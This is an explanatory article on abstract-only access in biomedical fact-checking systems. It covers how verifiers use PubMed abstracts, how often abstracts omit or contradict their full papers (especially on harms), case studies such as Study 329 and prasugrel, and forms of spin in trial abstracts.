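# Abstract-only access to paywalled biomedical literature in search-augmented fact checking

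## What does a fact checker see when it can read only abstracts?

Automated fact checking uses software to judge whether a statement is true, or at least whether published evidence supports it. In biomedicine, a typical statement is "this drug lowers the risk of stroke", and the evidence is mostly journal articles. The system that judges the statement, called a verifier, usually runs on a language model. A search-augmented verifier first searches for evidence, so it does not have to rely on what the model learned in training.

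The abstract of a journal article, a summary of a few hundred words by its authors, is usually free to read, but the full paper is often behind a publisher's paywall. Many biomedical verifiers therefore have abstract-only access, meaning they can read a paper's title and abstract but not its body, tables or supplements. When an abstract overstates the paper's result, a verifier that cannot read the rest will tend to repeat the overstatement and cite the paper as support.

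### From a text to a verdict

The verifier usually starts with a whole text, such as a news story or a chatbot's answer. It, or another model that runs before it, splits the text into statements that can each be true or false alone. "Drug X prevents heart attacks and is safe in older patients" becomes two claims, because a trial may support one and undercut the other. Mistakes in splitting affect every later step. If "in older patients" is dropped, for example, those steps check a broader claim than the text made. Research systems often start from ready-made single claims, so their scores don't measure splitting errors.

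*Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* (Saglain, 2026) compared several ways of building search queries for PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical literature. It used 100 claims from SciFact, a benchmark of expert-written scientific claims that lists evidence papers for 64 of them. PubMed requires a record to match every term in a query, so a full sentence matches very little. When the program sent the claim itself, minus filler words, it found a listed paper for 4 of the 64 claims, or 6%. When the language model wrote its own short queries, such as "chenodeoxycholic acid energy expenditure", the figure rose to 19–20%. That is still low, but it undercounts useful finds because another paper on the same question may serve just as well.

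Even a poor search produces better citations than no search. Without a search tool, the two small Gemini models in Saglain's test cited 335 PubMed IDs from memory. Of these, 327 belonged to real papers, but another model judged only 3 of those relevant to the claim.

The search tool then returns a handful of records. Saglain's agent got up to five per search and was allowed four searches, but it averaged fewer than two. The program cut each abstract at 1,500 characters, or roughly 230 words. Many medical journals allow 250 to 350 words, and the conclusion comes last, so the cut can remove it. Other systems narrow the evidence further. *Combining Evidence and Reasoning for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Barone, Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which a retrieval program ranks text from PubMed abstracts and passes on at most three pieces of evidence per claim. A language model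 writes a justification from that evidence, and a separate classifier assigns the label based on the claim, the evidence and the justification.

In simpler designs, one model both compares the claim with the abstracts and labels it. The model's prompt contains the claim, the abstracts, and an instruction to judge only from what is there. Its verdict is "supported", "refuted", or "not enough information". Saglain's prompt reserves the third for evidence that "does not directly address the claim". That verdict describes the evidence in hand, so a claim that gets it may well be true. Some systems drop this option at the end and force a choice between the other two. BioCheck Agent, a verifier that its developers trained on such verdicts, does this.

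*DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the task as assigning a label *y* (supports, contradicts, or not enough information) to a claim *c* and a cited reference *r*, based on the evidence in the cited work. An abstract-only verifier instead computes its label as *f*(*c*, *e*), where *e* is the abstract of *r*. Whether the two labels agree depends on how well the abstract represents the full work.

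### What the record holds and what the paper holds

A PubMed record contains the title, authors, journal and date, the abstract, subject headings, a publication type such as "randomized controlled trial", and links to any correction or retraction notice. The National Library of Medicine revises the publication types from year to year; "Evidence Synthesis" is new for 2026, according to NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (2026). The record often links to the full text but never includes it, according to the library's *MEDLINE/PubMed Citations*. Sometimes the abstract is missing too, and a fact checker has to rely on the title. Of the 36.6 million PubMed records downloaded for *A text mining and ontology-based approach using phenotypes to obtain relevant literature*, 69.2% had abstract text.

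Clinical trials best show what the record leaves out. In a randomised trial, chance decides which participants get the treatment being tested and which get a placebo or the usual care. With enough participants, the groups start out much alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. Before the trial begins, the investigators name its primary outcome, the result they designed the trial to test, and base the number of participants on it. The other results they measure are secondary outcomes.

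Suppose a trial of a heart drug has 1,000 people in each group, and its primary outcome is death within two years. If 100 people die on the drug and 120 on placebo, the risk ratio is 0.10 / 0.12 = 0.83, which a press office could describe as 17% fewer deaths. But a difference of 20 deaths can easily arise by chance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated trials, runs from 0.65 to 1.07. That range includes 1, which would mean the drug has no effect.

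The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing. In this trial it is about 0.15, which is above the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. So the trial has not shown that the drug prevents deaths, but it has not shown that the drug is useless either, because the data are compatible with a true ratio of 0.65, which would be a large benefit.

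Secondary outcomes need more caution because there are usually many of them. If investigators test 20 independent outcomes of a drug that does nothing, each at the 0.05 threshold, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A significant secondary outcome is therefore weak evidence when the trial's primary outcome failed. A reader can recognize this only if they know that the primary outcome failed and how many other outcomes the investigators tested.

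An abstract has room for the main result, perhaps one or two others, and a sentence on safety. Sadeghi and colleagues list methodological details, experimental conditions, quantitative results and limitations among the things that abstracts often omit. The full paper's methods section explains who could join the trial, how the investigators measured each outcome, which outcome was primary and how they handled people who dropped out. The results tables give each outcome with its confidence interval. Another table counts adverse events, which are medical problems that participants had during the trial, whether or not the treatment caused them. Subgroup analyses compare the treatments among some of the participants, such as those with a previous stroke. Supplements often include the trial protocol and longer safety tables.

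### Why systems stop at the abstract

Designers know about the omissions, and several explain why they accept them. Barone and colleagues chose abstracts because they are dense with information and because of "common restrictions on access to full-text articles". Wang, Ma and Ni (2026), who introduced BioCheck Agent in *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search*, cite the length of full papers and their "inconsistent availability".

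Length matters partly because longer texts cost more to process. An abstract is perhaps 400 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, while a full trial report can easily reach 10,000 or more. A verifier that reads 25 papers for one claim would process about 250,000 tokens of full text instead of 10,000 tokens of abstracts. Some current models can take in that much at once, so length is no longer the hard limit it was, but the cost still grows with every claim.

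The most careful defence of reading only abstracts comes from a task related to fact checking. In *Affinage*, Di Bernardo and Cheeseman (2026) used language models to summarise what each human gene does from PubMed abstracts, then tested what full text would add on a sample of 100 genes. Because of paywalls, they could retrieve only about 46% of the cited papers, and reading those used about 15 times as many tokens. On the 76 genes where both versions had substantial content, the full-text version extracted 1,075 findings, 16.2% more than the 925 from abstracts. But when a model from a different family compared the finished summaries, it rated the full-text version better 20 times and the abstract version better 24 times, with 33 ties. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman conclude that abstracts are the right default for their purpose.

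The conclusion seems fair for summaries of a gene's function, although a test with full text for fewer than half the papers is only partial. Such a summary needs the main finding, which authors put in the abstract. The conclusion applies poorly to clinical claims. Checking a claim about a drug often depends on a qualification, such as a failed primary outcome or a harm in one group of patients, and authors are most likely to leave out these details when they write the abstract.

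Di Bernardo and Cheeseman also argue that reading only abstracts makes a system miss information but does not make it less accurate, because their evaluation marks any statement that goes beyond the retrieved abstracts as unsupported. The evaluation can catch a model overstating an abstract, but it treats the abstract as true, so it cannot detect when the abstract itself overstates the paper's findings. Barone and colleagues make a similar assumption when they write that abstracts give sufficient context for validating medical claims.

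### How much full text is within reach

Paywalls are an obstacle, though a smaller one than they used to be. PubMed contains more than 40 million citations and abstracts, according to *Standalone Intra-Articular Injections for Temporomandibular Joint Disorders*, a review that used a March 2026 search of the database. Its sister archive of free full-text papers, PubMed Central, has 11.8 million articles. The two collections don't match exactly, but the ratio suggests that the archive has the full text of about three in ten papers that a fact checker can find in PubMed.

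Newer papers are more likely than older ones to be free to read. *Open Access Data and the Publishing Industry*, from the academic publishers' trade association STM, counts 4.2 million articles, reviews and conference papers published across all fields in 2025. Of these, 44% were gold open access, meaning that the final published version was free to everyone from the first day. Another 3% were green, with a free copy in a repository, often the accepted manuscript rather than the final version. A further 3% were bronze, free on the publisher's website but without a clear, lasting open licence. About half were available only to subscribers. In 2024, gold was 40% and subscription-only was 54%, according to STM's *Total View*, and in 2014 the subscription-only share was 70%. Medical claims often rest on trials from those earlier years.

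The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major public funder of medical research, has since changed its rules. NIH's *Public Access Policy Details* requires authors to deposit the accepted manuscript of any NIH-funded paper in PubMed Central if a journal accepts it on or after July 1, 2025, and the archive makes it public on the day of publication. The older policy allowed an embargo of up to 12 months, and the UC Santa Cruz Office of Research's *NIH accelerates effective date for the 2024 NIH Public Access Policy* (2025) calls its removal the most significant change. Fact checkers can now read these papers in the weeks after publication, when people tend to repeat claims about them. The policy does not cover papers that journals accepted earlier, which keep their old terms, or trials that a drug company paid for without NIH money.

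An article that is free to read may not be licensed for machine use. Anyone may open any PubMed Central article in a browser, but programs may fetch articles in bulk only through four designated services. PubMed Central's *PMC Article Datasets* states that "not all articles in PMC are available for text mining". The largest collection open to programs, the Open Access Subset, consists of articles available under Creative Commons or similar licences, or with the publisher's permission. Some of those licences prohibit commercial use, which matters to a company that sells a fact checker. PubMed Central's data format has separate markers for whether an article's text is under embargo, whether it carries an open licence, and whether the article has supplementary material.

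The team that downloaded 36.6 million PubMed records also took every full text it could get from PubMed Central's download service, 6.1 million in all. That is only about half of what people can read in the archive, though the counts come from different dates.

The NIH policy gives programs more access than its wording suggests, because manuscripts that reach the archive under a funder's policy carry a default licence that permits text mining, and programs can retrieve them as XML or plain text. However, in the dataset of these manuscripts, PubMed Central provides supplementary files only for those with a Creative Commons licence. A verifier could therefore have lawful access to the text of an NIH-funded trial but lack the supplementary file with the full table of adverse events.

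How often a system finds a paper's full text therefore depends on where it looks and which papers it needs. Sadeghi and colleagues searched for 412 papers behind a set of scientific claims and found abstracts for 94.9% and full text for 80.8%, well above the 46% in the gene study. They searched more places, including publishers' pages, and used a language model to search the web for free copies on preprint servers and university sites. Their mix of papers was also different. Neither full-text figure is a good estimate for clinical trials as a whole, but the higher one suggests that some systems read only the abstract when they could have retrieved the full text.

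### Two ways to be wrong

Abstract-only access can spoil a verdict in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

In the simpler case, the abstract does not address the claim. Suppose someone asserts that the invented heart drug raises the risk of kidney injury, and the abstract does not mention kidneys. The right verdict on that evidence is "not enough information", even if a table in the full paper would settle the matter. The user gets no answer but is not misled.

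This depends on the verifier abstaining when it should, and models differ a good deal in this. Sadeghi and colleagues gave several models a claim and a single abstract. Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned "supports" for 34% of the cases whose correct label was "not enough information". GPT-5.4 made the opposite error, withholding judgement on 33% of the claims that the abstract did support. In Saglain's test, the agents that wrote their own queries recognised only 33% and 42% of the claims that the benchmark marks as lacking evidence, though some of their apparent mistakes may reflect other papers they found in PubMed. A better model or a stricter prompt can get more of these cases right from the same abstract.

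The second case is more dangerous. Suppose the abstract of the heart trial ends by stating that the drug reduced hospital admissions and was well tolerated, and the claim being checked is that the drug is effective and safe in heart patients. In the full paper, deaths did not differ significantly, admissions were one of 20 secondary outcomes, and a table in the supplement shows twice as many kidney injuries on the drug as on placebo. A verifier with only the abstract returns "supported". In the notation above, the verdict *f*(*c*, *e*) is correct for the abstract *e* but wrong about the trial, because *e* misrepresents *r*. Researchers call such favourable reporting spin, whether or not the authors intended it.

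A more capable model is little better at avoiding this error, because the facts that would change the verdict are not in its input. It might notice that the abstract contains surprisingly little about deaths and become more cautious, but it cannot look up the answer. The usual safeguards also miss the error, because the paper exists, it is relevant, and any sentence the verifier quotes does appear in the abstract.

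Escalation, which means fetching the full text only when the abstract does not settle the claim, has the same weakness. The pipeline of Sadeghi and colleagues opens the paper only if the first stage, which reads the abstract, returns "not enough information". In their tests, 67% of cases ended at the abstract. This rule helps when the abstract doesn't address the claim, but if the abstract makes a wrong claim without hedging, the first stage returns "supported" and the pipeline never opens the paper.

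## What do full papers report that their abstracts leave out or contradict?

Surveys comparing abstracts with their full papers have found mismatches in between 4% and 98% of abstracts. The rates vary this much mostly because the surveys defined a mismatch differently.

### How often abstracts and papers disagree

Abstracts sometimes contain figures that differ from the paper's or don't appear in it. In *Accuracy of Data in Abstracts of Published Research Articles*, Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister (1999) took 44 articles from each of six general medical journals, including *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An examiner looked for the source of every figure in each abstract in the paper's text, tables and charts. An abstract counted as deficient if any figure was missing from the paper or differed from it by more than proper rounding. Of the 264 abstracts, 104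 (39%) were deficient, with rates ranging from 18% in the best journal to 68% in the worst.

Many of the errors were trivial. One abstract described "42 consecutive patients" where the paper had 44, of whom 42 agreed to take part. Another put 15-year survival from a blood disease at 48%, while the paper's text had 58%. A verifier with abstract-only access would mark the 48% figure as supported because it could not see the discrepancy. Pitkin and colleagues checked whether the abstract's contents appeared in the paper, but not whether the paper's important findings appeared in the abstract. For clinical claims, omissions of those findings probably matter more than such discrepancies.

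A later scoping review gathered 17 surveys and reviews of this kind and found a median inconsistency rate of 39%. For major inconsistencies, such as a different primary outcome or main result, the median was 19%. The 19% comes from four surveys that all compared conference abstracts with papers published later, and data can change in between. It therefore doesn't carry over to a PubMed verifier, which mostly reads abstracts that journals published together with the paper. Conclusions seem to change less than data. In *Prepublication abstract-only reports compared with full-text manuscripts for randomised controlled trials* (2024), outcome data matched in 39 of 77 trials and the authors' conclusions matched in 75.

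Nascimento, Ostelo and colleagues (2021), in *Do not make clinical decisions based on abstracts of healthcare research*, collected 22 surveys covering 2,025 randomised trials and 551 systematic reviews (papers that pool the studies on a question). They excluded conference abstracts. Rates of inconsistency between abstracts and full papers ranged from 7% to 98%. They concluded that abstracts in every field of healthcare were inconsistent with their papers, but their threshold was low, since any rate above 5% met it.

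The two ends of the range measure different things. In 200 trials of treatments for low back pain, 98% of abstracts contained at least one item of spin. Such an abstract can still match its paper if the paper contains the same spin. In 144 rheumatology trials, 7% of abstracts had conclusions that did not fit the full text.

Some of the high rates in between were wrongly calculated from odds ratios. In one survey of 164 cancer trials, the odds of a spun conclusion were 5.2 times as high when the primary outcome was not significant as when it was. Nascimento and colleagues divided 5.2 by 6.2 and entered the result, 84%, as the share of inconsistent abstracts. That calculation works only if the comparison group's share is 50%. The odds ratio would also be 5.2 if 5% of abstracts had spin when the primary outcome was significant and 21% did when it was not. Their 75% figure for a set of 350 surgical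 trials comes from the same calculation.

The effect of the definition is clearest when one team applies several definitions to the same papers. *Reporting quality of abstracts and inconsistencies with full text articles* (Kamel and El-Sobky, 2023) did this for 55 observational studies of treatments in children's orthopaedics. Its rates range from 11% to 71% depending on the definition, though the sample was small and not random.

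| What counted as a mismatch | Sample | Share of abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion differs from the paper's | 114 cancer trials, in Nascimento and colleagues | 10% |
| Figures on patients or disease differ from the paper's | 55 orthopaedic studies, Kamel and El-Sobky | 11% |
| Conclusion goes further than the paper's results justify | 51 of the same studies | 18% |
| Any figure differs from the paper's or is absent from it | 264 general medical articles, Pitkin and colleagues | 39% |
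| Some rules on who could take part appear only in the paper | 55 orthopaedic studies, Kamel and El-Sobky | 71% |
| At least one item of spin in the abstract | 200 back pain trials, in Nascimento and colleagues | 98% |

The relevant row for a fact checker depends on the claim. If the claim restates a study's main conclusion, the abstract will usually agree with the paper, though an error in one abstract in ten is not small when the question is whether a drug works. If the claim is about which patients a treatment suits, the abstract often lacks the information, because eligibility criteria are the detail abstracts most often omit.

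### Harms

Abstracts are especially likely to leave out harms. *Abstracts in high profile journals often fail to report harm* (Bernal-Delgado and Fisher, 2008) examined a random sample of 363 randomised trials published in high-impact medical journals in 2003. The main text reported on harm in some way in 243 of the papers, but only 130 of those (53.5%) also mentioned harm in the abstract. Abstracts included statistically significant harms more often, but 13 of 54 still left them out.

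Of the 135 abstracts that mentioned harm, 54 included any numbers, and only 33 had a p-value or a confidence interval. The other 81 used phrases such as "there were no differences in adverse events". That phrase is weak evidence of safety in a small trial, and half of the trials in this sample had fewer than 200 participants. If a drug tripled the rate of a serious event from 1% to 3%, investigators with 100 people in each group would expect three cases against one. That difference is far from statistically significant, so they could truthfully report that they found no significant difference.

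In this sample, the abstracts of company-funded trials mentioned harm more often than those of publicly funded trials. The company-funded trials were about twice as large on average, and the difference was no longer significant once Bernal-Delgado and Fisher adjusted for trial size. Larger trials find more harms, and authors seem to mention a harm in the abstract mainly when it is statistically significant.

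Newer trials do somewhat better, at least in cancer. *Quality of adverse event reporting in phase III randomized controlled trials* (Komorowski, MacKay and Pezo, 2020) reviewed 166 large trials of drugs for breast and colorectal cancer from 2005 to 2018. All but one of the papers reported harms in the body, but only 59.6% did so in the abstract. These drugs have well-known and often severe side effects, so the other trials probably had harms worth mentioning in their abstracts. Among the orthopaedic studies from 2018 to 2022 that Kamel and El-Sobky reviewed, 38% of abstracts did not mention complications.

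The CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) checklists, which many journals ask authors to follow, have included one for abstracts since 2008. According to Komorowski and colleagues' summary of it, an abstract should include the trial's design, who could take part, the primary outcome, how many people were randomised and analysed, the size and precision of the main effect, harms, the registration number and the source of funding. The CONSORT group considers 250 to 300 words enough to cover all of these items.

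The checklist calls only for "important" adverse events and leaves authors to decide which ones qualify. Bernal-Delgado and Fisher objected to the word "important" when the checklist was new, because it could mean statistically significant or important to patients. Rare deaths matter to patients but will almost never reach statistical significance in a single trial.

Authors have also been slow to follow the checklist. *Evaluating the completeness of the reporting of abstracts* (2023) reports that trial abstracts in ten nursing journals have followed it more closely since 2009, but harms are still among the items they most often omit. CONSORT also has separate recommendations on harms, and the first item covers the title and abstract. *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* (2013) lists six earlier reviews' scores for trials on that item, which range from 12% to 88%. Some of that variation must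 come from how strictly the reviewers marked.

Full papers sometimes leave out harms too. A third of the papers in the 2003 sample had nothing on harm in the text. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025) cites a review of 133 trial reports in six general medical journals, in which 27% gave no information on severe adverse events and 48% gave none on patients who withdrew because of one. In the cancer trials, 59% of papers did not test whether adverse event rates differed between groups. A verifier that has read the whole paper should therefore still return "not enough information" for some safety claims.

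### What a silent abstract is worth

In Bernal-Delgado and Fisher's sample, 228 abstracts did not mention harm. Almost half of their papers (113) did report on harm, and 13 (about 6%) reported a statistically significant harm. Among the 135 papers whose abstracts mentioned harm, 30% reported a statistically significant harm.

So an abstract's silence about harm is some evidence that the trial found no significant harm, but a verifier can't tell which 13 of the 228 are the exceptions. An omitted harm is harder to detect than a wrong number, which another source may contradict, because the abstract still reads as complete and looks the same as the abstract of a trial in which nobody came to harm.

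A verifier that abstains when an abstract lacks evidence can still handle a direct question about a harm, but many clinical claims depend on safety without mentioning it. For example, "Drug X is a good option for older patients with heart failure" is partly a claim about harm, since a drug that prevents hospital admissions but causes falls may not be a good option. If the abstract reports a clear benefit and nothing against the drug, the verifier can easily return "supported". To avoid this, it would have to identify safety as part of the claim and treat the abstract's silence about harms as missing evidence.

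### Study 329

The best-documented case is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in teenagers with depression. Keller, Ryan and colleagues reported the trial in *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression* (2001). They randomly assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or placebo. GlaxoSmithKline, paroxetine's maker, paid for the trial.

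The paper's PubMed abstract ends with "Paroxetine is generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents." The only safety figures it gives are the shares of patients who stopped treatment because of adverse effects, which were 9.7% on paroxetine, 6.9% on placebo and 31.5% on imipramine. It does not mention suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or any serious adverse events on paroxetine.

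The body of the paper, in its section on adverse effects, reports that 11 of the 93 patients on paroxetine had a serious adverse event, compared with 2 of the 87 on placebo. The p-value for that difference is about 0.02. Ten of the 11 had psychiatric problems, and for five of them the paper uses the term "emotional lability", with suicidal ideation and gestures in brackets as examples. The treating doctors attributed only one of the 11 events, a headache, to paroxetine.

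In 2015 independent researchers published a reanalysis in *The BMJ*, working from tens of thousands of pages of original trial documents, according to Doshi (2015), an editor at the journal. They found that neither drug worked better than placebo and that both increased harms, which for paroxetine included suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The researchers had the original case report forms, the records that doctors fill in for each patient, for 34% of the participants. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, these forms allowed them to reclassify as "suicidality" some events that the company had coded under milder labels such as "mood lability".

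A verifier that reads only the abstract would label the claim "paroxetine is well tolerated by teenagers with depression" as "supported", because the abstract's last sentence is nearly identical to it. In the full paper, serious adverse events were five times as common on the drug as on placebo, so the verdict should be "refuted", or at the very least "not enough information". With the reanalysis, there is little doubt that it should be "refuted". But the full paper only helps a verifier that gives more weight to the counts than to the paper's interpretation of them. Keller and colleagues also described the drug as safe and effective in the body of the paper, so a verifier that looks for a sentence to quote would find one and return the same wrong verdict with more confidence.

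The claim that paroxetine is effective has a different problem, which a careful reader could spot in the abstract itself. Keller and colleagues had two primary outcomes on a standard depression scale: response, meaning a final score of 8 or less or a fall of at least half, and the change in total score. The abstract's list of significant results includes neither in that form. It gives "score ≤ 8" without the alternative of a fall by half, and it omits the change in total score. But even a careful reader could not have learned about the suicidal events from the abstract. The closest hint in the PubMed record is a subject heading, "Paroxetine / adverse effects", which indicates that the paper discusses side effects but not what they were. A verifier that reads only the title and abstract doesn't see this heading.

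The journal published its first warning about the paper on September 30, 2025. It was an expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to doubts about a paper while the journal investigates. Other papers had cited the article 451 times by then, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The notice doesn't specify the concerns, and Doshi called it "devoid of detail". It came a few weeks after the attorney George Murgatroyd sued the journal's owner and publisher to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because Murgatroyd lacked standing, and the journal's review was still open when Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026) appeared in April. Murgatroyd has also complained to the National Library of Medicine. His *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed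 Reevaluation* (2026) asks it, among other things, to show the notice prominently in the PubMed record.

The section that lists the serious adverse events is behind the journal's paywall. The journal charged $41.50 for the full paper, according to Murgatroyd's lawsuit.

### Prasugrel and patients with a previous stroke

Study 329 is an extreme case. GlaxoSmithKline paid $3 billion in 2012 to settle charges, including an allegation that it had helped publish a misleading article about the trial. But an abstract can also omit a finding when the authors have done nothing wrong, and subgroup findings are easily left out.

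TRITON-TIMI 38 compared two drugs that prevent blood clots, prasugrel and the older clopidogrel. Its 13,608 participants had had a heart attack or were at immediate risk of one, and doctors planned to open their blocked arteries, usually with a stent. The main report appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007. The primary outcome was death from cardiovascular causes, a nonfatal heart attack or a nonfatal stroke. It occurred in 9.9% of patients on prasugrel and 12.1% on clopidogrel, a hazard ratio of 0.81 with a confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.90. (A hazard ratio is similar to a risk ratio but takes into account when events happen.)

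The abstract is good by the standards of the surveys above. It gives the primary outcome with its confidence interval, and it reports major bleeds in 2.4% of patients versus 1.8% and fatal bleeds in 0.4% versus 0.1%. Its conclusion includes both the benefit and the bleeding. However, the abstract has no information on patients who had had a stroke before the trial.

About 4% of the participants had previously had a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (mini-stroke). In the body of the paper, the investigators combined deaths, heart attacks, strokes and major bleeds into one measure of net benefit and looked for groups that did badly. Patients with a previous stroke or mini-stroke did worse on prasugrel than on clopidogrel (hazard ratio 1.54, confidence interval 1.02 to 2.32). Of these patients, six of the 262 on prasugrel bled inside the skull, compared with none of the 256 on clopidogrel.

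The US Food and Drug Administration approved prasugrel in 2009 with a boxed warning, its strongest kind, against giving the drug to anyone who has had a stroke or mini-stroke. The label lists the trial's stroke rates for these patients as 6.5% on prasugrel and 1.2% on clopidogrel.

A group this small barely changes the average. If 96% of patients gain 2.5 percentage points from a drug and the other 4% lose 5 points, the average gain is 0.96 × 2.5 − 0.04 × 5 = 2.2 points, which matches the trial's overall difference. An abstract can therefore report the average correctly and still leave out a serious harm to one patient in 25.

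A fact checker that reads only the abstract could easily mark the claim "prasugrel is a better choice than clopidogrel for heart attack patients who have had a stroke" as "supported", because the abstract reports a benefit in heart attack patients and gives no exceptions. A stricter one might notice that the abstract has no result for patients who have had a stroke and return "not enough information". The correct verdict based on the full paper is "refuted". People are more likely to make the general claim that prasugrel prevents more heart attacks than clopidogrel in heart attack patients. Both the abstract and the full paper support that claim, but the "supported" verdict can still harm a reader who has had a stroke and takes it as advice.

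### When the full text misleads

Reading the full paper can also mislead a fact checker, because papers often contain a dozen or more subgroup results and some of them will be flukes.

Suppose a drug works equally well in men and women, and a trial with equal numbers of both has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Analyzing each sex separately halves the sample, which lowers the chance of a significant result to about 51% for each. The chance that exactly one sex has a significant result is 2 × 0.51 × 0.49, or about 50%, so about half of such trials will produce a paper with a table in which the drug appears to work in only one sex. A verifier that checks "drug X works in women" against the full paper could easily return "refuted" because of that table, even though the overall result in the abstract is the better guide.

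The best-known example of a misleading subgroup result comes from ISIS-2, a trial of more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, which found in 1988 that aspirin clearly reduced deaths. When the investigators divided the participants by star sign, aspirin appeared to do slightly more harm than good for those born under Gemini or Libra. They published this result to warn against taking subgroup results at face value, but a program that extracts findings from tables could easily turn it into a claim.

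The prasugrel finding could also have been a fluke, because the investigators had not planned the analysis and the lower end of the confidence interval was barely above 1. But it was supported by a test for interaction, which compares the drug's effect in one group with its effect in everyone else (p = 0.006). That is the right comparison, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another may reflect only the groups' sizes. The finding also made medical sense, since a stronger drug against clotting can be expected to cause more bleeding in a brain already damaged by a stroke. A verifier would need to look for that kind of support before letting a subgroup result overturn the main one.

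## What is spin, and how common is it in abstracts?

Spin is reporting that makes results look more favourable than the data warrant. An abstract can mislead in this way even if every figure in it matches the paper, because authors choose which results to include and how to describe them. Most surveys of spin in trials rely on a definition that Isabelle Boutron and colleagues published in 2010. Authors spin a trial, by this definition, if its primary outcome is not statistically significant and they either present the treatment as beneficial or draw readers' attention away from that result. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan, Lateef and colleagues, 2019) applied the definition to heart trials.

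### How authors spin a result

One common form of spin is to stress a favorable secondary outcome. Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), in *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, found it more often than any other form in allergy and immunology trials. A mild example is the abstract of a trial of exercise for menopausal symptoms, one of five abstracts that Shinohara and colleagues (2017) used in an experiment on doctors. The primary outcome was hot flushes and similar symptoms, which exercise did not reduce. The abstract's conclusion includes that result, but adds that exercise "may result in small improvements in sleep quality, insomnia and depression". Those improvements were not significant after the investigators corrected for multiple comparisons.

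The same trial shows why reporting only the change within one group is misleading. Symptoms fell by 2.4 episodes a day among the women who exercised (confidence interval 1.7 to 3.0), so an author could truthfully write that they fell significantly. But they fell by 2.6 a day among the women who carried on as usual. Many conditions ease with time, which is why trials have a comparison group. The exercise researchers reported both figures, but *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* found that 40 of 87 articles on treatments for ringing in the ears focused on changes within groups.

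Authors also stress favourable subgroups, or write of a "trend" when a result misses the threshold for significance. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of both. In a trial for myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, the response rate did not differ significantly between the groups at an interim analysis. The investigators then described a "trend to higher response" in an exploratory subgroup, where the p-value was 0.1. The word "trend" suggests that the p-value was moving towards 0.05, but it could have risen or fallen if they had enrolled more patients.

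Another form of spin is to call two treatments equivalent because the trial found no significant difference. Suppose 36 of 40 fillings survive with a standard material and 32 of 40 with a new one. The difference is not significant, but the confidence interval runs from about 25 percentage points worse for the new material to about 5 points better. A dentist who reads that the two performed equally well would not expect that the new material could lead to about 25 more failures per 100 fillings. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports such claims in 12 of the 51 abstracts checked for spin.

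Eight of those 51 abstracts recommended the treatment anyway. Another abstract in Shinohara and colleagues' experiment comes from a trial comparing galantamine with risperidone for behavioural symptoms in dementia. Galantamine was not significantly better on any primary outcome, but the abstract recommends it as a first-line treatment, except for patients with prominent irritation and agitation.

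### A breast cancer trial, step by step

*Double-blind, randomized trial comparing the efficacy and tolerability of fulvestrant versus anastrozole* (Osborne, Pippen and colleagues, 2002) tested two hormonal drugs in 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had worsened on earlier hormonal treatment. The hazard ratio for the primary outcome, the time until the cancer progressed again, was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14, p = 0.43). The abstract concludes that fulvestrant was "at least as effective as anastrozole, with efficacy end points slightly favoring fulvestrant", and that it is an additional treatment option.

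A ratio below 1 favours fulvestrant. The best estimate is that cancers progressed at an 8% lower rate on fulvestrant, but the data are compatible with anything from a 26% lower rate to a 14% higher one. So the trial neither showed that fulvestrant is better nor ruled out that it is somewhat worse.

To show that a drug is at least as effective as another, investigators normally set a margin in advance, the largest loss of benefit they would accept, and check that the confidence interval excludes any larger loss. Fulvestrant would pass if the margin were a hazard ratio of 1.25, because the upper limit of its interval is 1.14, but it would fail with a stricter margin of 1.10. The abstract contains no margin, so its readers can't tell whether the trial justified "at least as effective". This is fairly mild spin, since the interval does exclude a large disadvantage.

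The phrase "slightly favoring fulvestrant" is harder to defend. Tumours shrank in 17.5% of women on each drug. Cancer shrank or stayed stable for at least 24 weeks in 42.2% of women on fulvestrant and 36.1% on anastrozole, which is not a significant difference. The median time to progression was longer on fulvestrant (5.4 months against 3.4), but a median describes only the point at which half the patients have progressed. The hazard ratio, which uses the whole follow-up, was close to 1.

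The remaining outcome, duration of response, was secondary. Responses lasted a median of 19.0 months on fulvestrant and 10.8 on anastrozole, but those figures cover only the roughly 70 women who responded. Randomisation does not make the responders in each group alike, because the drugs affect who responds. An analysis of all the patients also favoured fulvestrant, with a ratio of 1.35 between the average durations, and this is the only significant efficacy result in the abstract.

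*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints the abstract beside a version that Boutron's team rewrote to remove the spin. The rewritten version includes two results that the original leaves out. The time until patients stopped benefiting from or taking the treatment did not differ significantly between the drugs, and 35.4% of women on fulvestrant had died, against 33.5% on anastrozole. The rewritten conclusion is that fulvestrant "was not more effective". Strictly, that overstates the evidence against fulvestrant, because the confidence interval still includes a 26% lower rate of progression.

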